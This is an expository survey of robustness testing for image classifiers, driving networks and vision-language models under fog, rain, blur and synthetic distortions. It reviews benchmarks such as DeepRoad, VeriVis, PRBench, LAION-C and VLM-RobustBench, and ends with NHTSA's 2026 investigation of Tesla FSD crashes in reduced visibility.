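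DeepTest also retrained Epoch on two-thirds of the foggy and rainy frames. Its average squared error on the remaining frames fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the split was random, and neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a different road.

### Snow and rain from YouTube

Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's simulated weather looks unrealistic. Its fog resembles smoke over a dimmed picture, and its rain is drawn as lines, whereas real rain usually wets the camera and blurs the view. When a network fails on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the failure comes from a flaw in the network or from the unrealistic picture.

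Their program, DeepRoad, uses a converter called UNIT, which learns weather from unpaired pictures, much like the converter in Robey and colleagues' training method. The clear frames came from Udacity. The team took 1,000 snow frames from a YouTube video of a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, and 1,000 rain frames from a recording of more than an hour called "Rain on a car roof". They removed the rain frames in which the wipers were moving.

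DeepRoad compares a network's steering angle for the original frame with its angle for the converted one and doesn't use the driver's angle. The table shows how many frames there were in which the two angles differed by more than 10 degrees and by more than 40 degrees. Rwightman and Autumn are two more networks from Udacity.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
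|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's result in rain is odd, because every difference above 10 degrees was also above 40. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly because, unlike Chauffeur, it makes no use of earlier frames. But the cause may instead be the converter, which treats each frame separately. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and the converter's snow and rain could jump about between frames in a way that real weather doesn't. The team judged realism by looking at single pictures, which would not reveal this.

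### Test generators with diffusion models

Several test generators from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by text or another picture. In *DILLEMA* (2025), one model describes an existing picture, a language model rewrites the description, and a diffusion model produces a picture to match. The project has released 125,000 test cases for ImageNet and 10,000 for a collection of driving scenes.

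Changing the setting in a diffusion model's prompt can also change the object in the image. If "a dog on grass" becomes "a dog in snow", the new image may show a different breed. ImageNet has separate labels for more than a hundred breeds, so a classifier that correctly identifies the new breed could be marked wrong because the test still expects the original one.

*AutoMT* (2025) edits only part of a driving scene, for example by adding a pedestrian. Language models choose the metamorphic rule, which may require the car's behavior to change after the edit. To keep successive frames consistent, the program edits one picture and passes it to a model that generates video from it. This should avoid the kind of flicker that may have misled Autumn. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies a diffusion model to scenes from Udacity's driving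 simulator and tests a small steering network on the results.

The method in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) searches for failures directly. For each test, it adjusts a small added network to steer the diffusion model towards a plausible picture that the tested system gets wrong. The paper reports 20 to 100% more relevant failures in a similar running time. Because a program searched for these pictures, they are adversarial perturbations, and their number doesn't show how often a car would meet one.

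### Checking every level of brightness

None of these programs can show that a network has no failures left to find. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, can show this for one photograph and one kind of change. Their program, VeriVis, tries every different picture that the change can produce and checks that

$$f\big(T(x;c)\big)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

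where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the photograph, $T$ the change, $c$ its strength and $C$ the permitted range. This is a metamorphic test too, since it compares the classifier's answer with its own earlier answer.

A range of brightness changes such as −100 to +100 contains infinitely many numbers, but pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Brightening a photograph by 10.3 or 10.4 steps gives the same file after rounding. The range therefore produces only 200 altered pictures, and VeriVis can test them all. Rotation also produces a limited number of pictures, because a pixel moves to a new place only once the angle is large enough. The table shows the largest possible number of pictures for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and the average time VGG-19 needed on a laptop.

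| Change | Range | Pictures | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to +100 | 200 | 5 seconds |
| Contrast | half to double | 32,512 | just under 4 minutes |
| Rotation | −2 to +2 degrees | 95,496 | 12 minutes |
| Slant | −0.01 to +0.01 | 250,000 | 31 minutes |

Combining changes multiplies the number of pictures to test. Brightness and rotation together would produce about 19 million versions of a single photograph, which VGG-19 would need more than 31 hours to classify. Pei and colleagues tested smaller combinations of blur, brightness and shifts on ten photographs. They found more failures than the product of the failure counts for the separate changes, so a classifier that passes each test separately may still fail when the changes occur together.

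Checking every value is worthwhile because failures don't always start at a certain strength and continue above it. In Pei and colleagues' blur example, the classifier did fail at every strength above a certain point. With brightness they found no obvious pattern, so a picture could pass at two levels and fail somewhere between them. DeepTest tried brightness only in steps of 10, so it could have missed such failures.

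On average, six ImageNet classifiers changed their answer at 22 to 43 of the 200 brightness levels. For five commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, the average was 25 to 101. Some of the services' changed answers may still have been right, because such services use broad categories and could switch from "dog" to "pet".

VeriVis found no failure for about 31.7% of photographs, averaged over four kinds of change to the picture, on one small network, MobileNet. One of the changes is mirroring, which includes turning the picture upside down. The result is certain for those photographs, but it doesn't extend to another photograph of the same object.

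Pei and colleagues built a simple fog effect by blurring one fixed fog pattern to different degrees, and VeriVis tested every degree of blur. A classifier that passed would be safe from that pattern on the photograph tested, but this guarantee doesn't extend to real weather, because real fog can take any number of other forms.

### What 3,000 passes can support

Random sampling allows a claim about pictures that nobody has tested, as long as they come from the same source as the tested ones. If a network fails on a share $p$ of all pictures, the chance that it passes $n$ independent random tests is

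$$(1-p)^n$$

A network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a $0.999^{3000}$ chance, or just under 5%, of passing all 3,000 tests, and a network with a higher rate has an even smaller chance. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, that upper limit rises to about 1 in 630.

Lower failure rates take more tests to show, and a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is poor for a carmaker, since at that rate the fleet of 100,000 cars in the sticker example would misread 5,000 signs a day.

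The tests have to be independent, so 3,000 frames from one drive don't count as 3,000 tests. They also have to come from the conditions the claim is about. If one picture in 2,000 shows a snow-covered road, a random sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing none. The network could fail on every snowy picture and the claim would still hold on average.

### PRBench and random noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, use random sampling to compare 229 trained networks on seven collections of pictures. They measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier still gives the correct label $y$ after a random change:

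$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The random numbers $\delta$ added to the pixels of picture $x$ can be no larger than $\gamma$. The measure is an average over all permitted $\delta$, not the worst case. The benchmark draws 100 random changes for each picture.

The following results, in per cent, are for a ResNet-18 on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise columns include only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise.

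| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0 |
| With adversarial perturbations | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

The attack fooled the ordinary network every time, but weak random noise hardly affected it. Testing only the worst case would make the network look useless even in conditions where it almost always works.

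In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose. But it lowers accuracy on clean pictures, to 83.83% from the ordinary network's 94.85%. Under weak noise, the adversarially trained network keeps 99.63% of its correct answers and the ordinary network keeps 97.64%, which leaves them correct on about 84% and 93% of all pictures. The adversarially trained network is correct more often only under strong noise, on about 80% of pictures against 45%.

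The benchmark also measures the share of pictures that keep their correct label in at least 99% of the random trials. This share is 98% for the adversarially trained network and 90% for the ordinary one. These are rough estimates because each picture gets only 100 trials. By the calculation above, even passing all 100 is evidence only that a picture's failure rate is below about 3%.

PRBench tests networks with noise added separately to each pixel. Fog and shadows change large areas of an image together, so a network's PRBench score can't be used as its failure rate on the road.

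### Rendered signs with known dirt and light

Sampling requires pictures that represent the conditions of interest. Sielemann and colleagues generate these pictures in a simulator, so the correct labels are known from the start. Their collection has 105,500 pictures, 500 for each of 211 German signs.

A neural network trained on more than 200 worn signs, which the city of Karlsruhe helped to provide, adds dirt, scratches and the remains of stickers. The simulator then places the sign on a pole in one of 327 surroundings, which also determine the lighting. In three-quarters of the pictures, it adds a tree that may cast a shadow. It imitates the camera last, following the path of real light, by adding exposure errors, lens flare, noise and motion blur. The collection includes the settings for every picture, so a tester can change one setting and keep the others fixed.

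The team checked how realistic the pictures are by comparing them with real photographs from the German collection GTSRB, using the 43 signs that both contain. A modern convolutional network labelled 98.3% of the real signs correctly when trained on the rendered ones, and 99.9% when trained on real ones. (The paper's text gives the gap as 1.2 percentage points, but its table gives 1.6.) A network trained on CATERED, an older simulated collection, reached only 76.4%.

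The network trained on real photographs labelled only 87 to 89% of the rendered signs correctly, depending on the rendering software. Sielemann and colleagues take this to mean that their pictures are a demanding test. The pictures may be demanding because they contain more dirt and difficult light than GTSRB, or because they are still unrealistic in some way, and the accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

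The team also used the collection to test the robustness of a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB. A series of statistical tests let them certify, at a chosen confidence level, an accuracy of 0.90 without motion blur, 0.88 with moderate blur and 0.84 with strong blur. It is unknown whether real motion blur would lower accuracy by the same six points. Sielemann and colleagues say that test pictures must meet much higher standards than training pictures, because a loss of accuracy on rendered signs has to correspond to a loss on real ones. Their simulator also leaves out the signs' reflective surface, so it can't yet replace photographs taken at night.

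## LAION-C and models trained on billions of web images

Simulated noise and fog, like rendered signs, are useful tests only if they predict how models perform on real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on altered pictures and on several collections of unaltered photographs. Models that handled the alterations unusually well mostly had no such advantage on the unaltered photographs.

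Most of those models had learned only from ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and they do much better on ImageNet-C, the set of fifteen simulated corruptions. They may be more robust in general, or their training pictures may already have contained the same kinds of blur and noise.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

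As with mCE, a better score on a difficult test may only reflect higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A labels 80% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75% of the pictures in a new collection. Model B labels 90% and 76% correctly. B is slightly more accurate on the new collection, but its accuracy falls by 14 points between the two sets, compared with five for A.

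To separate the two effects, the team plotted 78 models with ordinary training and fitted a curve $\beta$ through them. For any accuracy on ordinary pictures, the curve gives the accuracy one would expect on the new ones. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual and its expected accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on ordinary pictures and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the new ones. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on ordinary pictures usually score 70% on the new ones, and those that score 90% usually score 81%. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B has −5.

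A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model less accurate overall. Adversarial training gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of video frames, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network trained without it. The team therefore counts a method as useful only if it improves both effective robustness and accuracy on the new pictures.

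Researchers built ImageNetV2, one of the unaltered collections, by repeating ImageNet's original procedure with new photographs. The others included video frames and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

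However, none of these collections isolates weather or light. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in which photographs people picked, and training a network to handle fog would not obviously improve its accuracy on a different set of clear photographs. The low correlation is good evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness, but much weaker evidence about whether accuracy in simulated fog predicts accuracy in real fog.

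Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several kinds of unaltered photographs, and the gains were small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet labels instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. When networks were trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, their accuracy fell but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, which suggests that more pictures of the same kind don't improve effective robustness.

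Results were more encouraging on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and the best network with extra training data had 29.1.

### Sets of corruptions that predict better

A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that it matters which corruptions a test contains. A test with five kinds of noise and one change of colour mostly measures robustness to noise. They started from 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one helps with the other:

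$$O_{1,2}=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac12\Big(\frac{G_{1\to2}}{G_{2\to2}}+\frac{G_{2\to1}}{G_{1\to1}}\Big)\Big\}$$

$G_{1\to2}$ is how much training on corruption 1 raises accuracy under corruption 2, where accuracy is expressed as a share of clean accuracy. Suppose training on noise raises this share under blur by 0.10, and training on blur raises it by 0.25. The first fraction is then 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. If the second is 0.6, the overlap is their mean, 0.5.

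A program sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups with similar patterns of overlap. Five correspond roughly to movement of the picture, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour. The team then drew thousands of random test sets from the groups and compared 21 models' losses on these sets with their losses on five unaltered collections.

Sets of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.668 with the unaltered collections. Sets of six with one corruption from each group reached 0.716, higher than the 0.702 for ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions. Sets with three from each group reached 0.748. Sets of twelve that covered all six groups evenly reached 0.740, compared with 0.680 for the most uneven sets of twelve.

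The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest, and on ImageNetV2 ImageNet-C scores higher, at 0.857 against 0.785 for the balanced sets. The 0.857 also looks hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy without correcting for the usual trend. They state that their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101, so part of the agreement may come from stronger models losing less accuracy everywhere.

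### Blur and compression in the training pictures

Both studies assumed that models had trained mostly on clean pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this no longer holds. LAION is a public collection of captioned web pictures, in versions of 400 million and two billion or more, and it includes many foggy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. For a model trained on LAION, ImageNet-C is therefore no longer "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.

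Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found similar pictures for all four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital damage). This proves such pictures exist in LAION, but a handful of examples can't show how common they are.

Li and colleagues also compared the difficulty of LAION-C with that of a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. Strong models all scored about equally well on the ImageNet-C version, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely. However, Li and colleagues had set the strengths of their distortions so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing at the highest severity, so LAION-C was bound to be hard whether or not web images contain similar distortions.

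The last piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures by the averages and spread of the signals they produce inside a network, here one trained like CLIP. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This is the best of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on hand-picked examples or error rates. But it compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues found that a network can learn to handle a corruption from a very small share of its training pictures.

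### Six distortions that nobody meets outdoors

Li and colleagues invented six artificial distortions to test web-scale models on something they had not been trained on. They applied each distortion to 4,368 ImageNet pictures at five severities, which produced 131,040 pictures in total. They expect this to be enough to detect differences of 3% between models.

| Distortion | What the program does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
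|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a tiny photograph of similar average colour | tiles 4 pixels wide | tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | moves random regions sideways and shifts the colours apart | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% of the width |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture with short, bent lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | scatters squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes over 62% of the object | 1,000 shapes over 93% |
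| Stickers | scatters small pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces over 66% of the object | 1,200 pieces over 92% |
| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens squares of a grid in turn | by 50 brightness steps | by 150 to 255 steps |

The Stickers distortion has little in common with the stickers on German traffic signs. Its stickers show parts of other objects and hide two-thirds of the pictured object even at the mildest setting, while those used by Bayzidi and colleagues covered at most about a fifth of a sign. All six distortions stand in for whatever is absent from a model's training data, and none imitates a natural perturbation. At the higher severities, many of the pictures no longer show a recognisable object.

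To check whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. On the most severe stickers it reached only 14.3%, not far above the 6% expected from guessing among 16 categories.

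### People against models

For the comparison, 19 students each classified 600 pictures, making 11,400 trials in total. Each picture appeared about 6 centimetres wide for 2.5 seconds in a dark room, and students then had two seconds to click one of 16 symbols, such as a dog or a boat. They had practised on clean pictures and on other distortions, and earned a bonus for accuracy above 90% in a block.

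The team tested 58 vision models on the collection, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels. EVA-G, the best model overall, had learned to fill in hidden parts of 30 million pictures. ViT-H was trained on two billion captioned pictures from LAION, and the ResNet-50 only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
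|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

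People and the best models score about the same on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched pictures, though people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. The models' lead comes from the other three distortions (checkerboard, shapes and stickers). On the checkerboard, EVA-G scored 44 points higher than the average person. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers handle the checkerboard well because they process light and dark patches separately, and that training on partly hidden pictures prepares a model for shapes and stickers.

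The results for shapes and stickers are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures. Its main table, used above, gives ViT-H 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its breakdown by severity averages to about 12% and 45% for the same model before extra training. If the breakdown is right, ViT-H did worse than people on shapes and better on stickers.

The models also had an advantage over the students because they had trained on ImageNet photographs. Photographs of boats usually contain water, so a few blue patches between the stickers may be enough to identify a boat. Li and colleagues think the models probably used such background clues. A label reached this way still counts as correct in the test, but a car that recognises a pedestrian crossing by the pavement next to it will miss the crossing when the pavement looks different.

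### Whether they fail on the same pictures

Two observers with equal scores can fail on entirely different pictures. To measure this, Li and colleagues used error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on half of the pictures and a model on 70%. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 50%. If they actually agree on 65%, then $\kappa$ is 0.3. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

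The values for people and models were mostly between about 0.15 and 0.45, roughly the range earlier studies found for older models. People and models therefore share some difficulties but often fail on different pictures, even when their scores match. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini often named an object from one of the pasted pieces in the Stickers pictures.

It is hard to judge how low these values are. Each student saw different pictures, so nobody can calculate how well two people agree. Lucky guesses on nearly unreadable pictures also lower the agreement between any two observers.

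### Better at generalising, or familiar with the test

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures, rather than merely benefiting from familiar ones. Their strongest evidence is the scores on distortions that web pictures rarely contain, where ViT-H was almost three times as accurate as ResNet-50. ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models similarly. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the tests was 0.66, which means the model with the better ImageNet-C score also did better on LAION-C in about five of every six pairs of models. If familiarity fully explained the ImageNet-C scores, they should predict LAION-C scores less well.

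But web data may not be the reason for the improvement. The two best models, EVA-G and the related EVA02-L, were trained on 30 and 38 million pictures, far fewer than ViT-H. Web pictures may still have helped them indirectly, because EVA models learn partly by imitating a CLIP-type model. Clean accuracy matters too, as Taori and colleagues pointed out. Two medium-sized vision transformers in the test have almost the same clean accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%, but the one trained on two billion LAION pictures scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one trained on the larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. A large web collection clearly doesn't guarantee a high score, though the two models also differ in patch size, so the comparison doesn't prove that web data is useless.

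The direct way to find out whether a model has generalised to fog or learned it from training pictures is to train the same model twice, once on a full web collection and once with the foggy, noisy and blurred pictures removed, then test both in fog. The second model has generalised if it does as well as the first, but if it drops to the level of older networks, the first had learned fog from its training pictures. An easier check would be to count how often each corruption occurs in the collection and see whether the gains over older models are largest for the common ones. LAION-C reports neither test, though Li and colleagues cite research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that some test sets with unusual picture styles overlap with LAION's 400 million pictures. That finding doesn't cover weather.

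Someone who only needs a classifier to work in fog has little reason to care whether it needed foggy training pictures to do so, as long as the fog it is used in resembles the fog in those pictures. That condition may not hold, because people tend to upload the photographs that came out well. A web collection probably has many misty valleys and few pictures from a windscreen camera at night, with headlamps shining into dense fog. Robey and colleagues' training with learned snow lost more than half of its benefit when the snow came from a different collection.

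The distinction matters when a maker wants to treat a good result in fog as evidence about dust, smoke or a dirty lens. That inference is safer if the model generalises than if it has memorised fog. Either way, a few hundred labelled photographs from the maker's own cameras would be better evidence about fog than any ImageNet-C score. Web-scale training doesn't remove the problem, since even OpenCLIP-h lost accuracy on the photographs Baek and colleagues took with automatic exposure.

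### Vision-language models tested in 2026

The two conversational models tested on LAION-C date from 2024. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 newer ones with 4 to 30 billion parameters, all with freely available weights. (This is a different Saxena from the one who put black squares on traffic signs.) The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures with 49 kinds of change, most of them at three severities. The 869 questions from MMBench depend mainly on what the picture shows, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro require more reasoning and specialist knowledge.

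The table gives the average loss of accuracy on the MMBench questions, in percentage points, for two families of models.

| Change | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
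| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Upsampling, which resizes a picture by calculating new pixels between the old ones, did the most harm, causing losses of up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that stretching and resizing disturb the small patches these models cut a picture into, while noise and compression leave the layout intact. Letting a model reason at length before answering hardly helped. Under the strongest upsampling, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30.2 points without such reasoning, and its "thinking" version lost 30.8.

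At high severity, none of the five weather changes (fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter) was among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models in the main comparison. Each therefore lowered a model's MMBench score by at most 12.7 points, and Qwen3-VL-30B's by at most 5.7. These losses are small compared with ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C, but choosing from a few printed answers is easier than picking one of 1,000 labels.

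Saxena and colleagues stress that severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Their main example is glass blur, whose mildest version did the most harm in every family. That could also mean that the glass blur settings are in the wrong order. They also report a loss of 10.3 points from turning pictures upside down and 6.9 from mirroring them. Some of that loss may not reflect real errors, because mirroring a picture can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

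A model can sometimes answer a question correctly without the picture, so Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without pictures. They defined visual gain as the accuracy that the clean picture adds. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a small loss on MMMU-Pro can cancel most of the picture's contribution. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points from clean pictures on MMMU-Pro and lost 7.4 under the strongest elastic stretching, so it did slightly worse with the stretched pictures than with none.

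VLM-RobustBench also alters existing image files. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to what a household robot sees. Their 7,183 examples involve difficult materials, viewpoints, lighting or arrangements of objects, such as a glass cup, a dark room or a pile of tools. About 2,900 come from existing collections, and 1,660 are other real photographs. AI image editors produced the remaining 2,596 from ordinary pictures, and people checked the results.

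For part of the collection, the team compared accuracy on the same questions before and after editing. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for Qwen3-VL models and from 64.3% to 40.1% for the newer Qwen3.6 models. InternVL3.5 lost only 0.1 points, but it started at 10.0%, which left little room for a drop. These figures combine all four kinds of difficulty, so they don't show how much of the loss was due to light.

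Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the best of the 16 models, scored 58.1% over the whole collection, while GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini-3.1 scored 44.8%. In scenes that were too dark throughout, the three scored 55.3%, 41.8% and 44.3%, respectively. Without results for the same scenes in good light, it is impossible to tell how much the darkness lowered these scores.

Strict rules also lower the totals. In about 60% of the examples, the model has to mark a place or an object. When it has to draw a box, the answer counts only if the box overlaps almost perfectly with the correct one. GPT-5.5 met this standard for 15.0% of the boxes, and it would score 80.3% under the more usual requirement of half overlap. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may lower the scores of models that work out an answer step by step.

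The proposed remedy identifies the problem in a picture, repairs the picture with an image editor and shows the model both versions. Repairs include brightening a dark scene and enlarging a small object. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 43.2% to 49.0%. However, the editor was Qwen-Image-Edit, one of the two that had produced the artificial difficulties, and it may be better at undoing its own shadows and glare than real ones.

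## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system, not a single image classifier. It can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The software has to detect vehicles, people, traffic signals and the road in camera images, then plan a path. It can therefore fail in a way an ordinary classifier can't, by failing to detect a car. Like a classifier, it also has to recognise things in degraded images, and NHTSA is investigating nine crashes that happened in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions.

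### From the removal of radar to the engineering analysis

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward radar. In May 2021, Tesla announced it would drop the radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek. Around the same time, Tesla developed software that detects when the cameras have a poor view and sent it to new and existing cars as an update.

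On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The Verge's *Feds are investigating Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes in reduced visibility* (2024) gives the location as Rimrock, Arizona, and *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but Tesla's reasons are not public. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit of Tesla's late crash reports, which Tesla blamed on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

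NHTSA opened its first inquiry, a preliminary evaluation, on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes, including the one in Arizona, and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It published a closing summary and a new opening document, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The case now covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more incidents that may be related. The vehicle total, which rose partly because it includes newer models, counts cars equipped with FSD whether or not anything went wrong in them.

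NHTSA's figures for the nine crashes indicate one death and at least one injured person. News reports differ on how many of the crashes caused injuries, and NHTSA's table is confusing because it lists one death and one injury but two "injury incidents". The second injury incident may be the fatal crash, although the 2024 table apparently listed deaths and injuries separately.

NHTSA upgrades an investigation to an engineering analysis when it has found enough to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The upgrade could also give the agency a basis for seeking a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*. But NHTSA still calls the problem an "alleged defect", and it sometimes closes inquiries because the danger looks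 small. On 2 July 2026, for example, it closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

On the same day, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information about the visibility crashes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers were due on 12 August, but *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including the crash data. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have announced a recall or any other outcome by early December 2026. FSD was still on sale then, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that it had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

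### Detecting a poor view

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed the description to the degradation detection system, the software that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The investigation now focuses mainly on whether FSD detects fog it can't handle, rather than how well it drives in fog.

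For its July request, NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, such as dust in the air or a light source that prevents the software from classifying objects. The agency noted that wipers can clear some rain, headlights can help in some darkness, and changing the exposure may compensate for light shining into the camera. Low sun therefore counts only if the camera can't compensate for it.

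Tesla has not published how the detection works. NHTSA has asked for the training data, thresholds and numbers of correct and false alarms for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The detector is therefore probably a trained classifier that sorts camera views into usable and degraded ones. It has the same purpose as the laboratory detectors that Baek and colleagues tested, and it may make similar mistakes.

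Fog is particularly difficult because it hides distant objects first, so an image of a road with a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead can look much like one of an empty road. The software needs to estimate how far ahead it could detect a vehicle, and a general score for image quality may not be enough.

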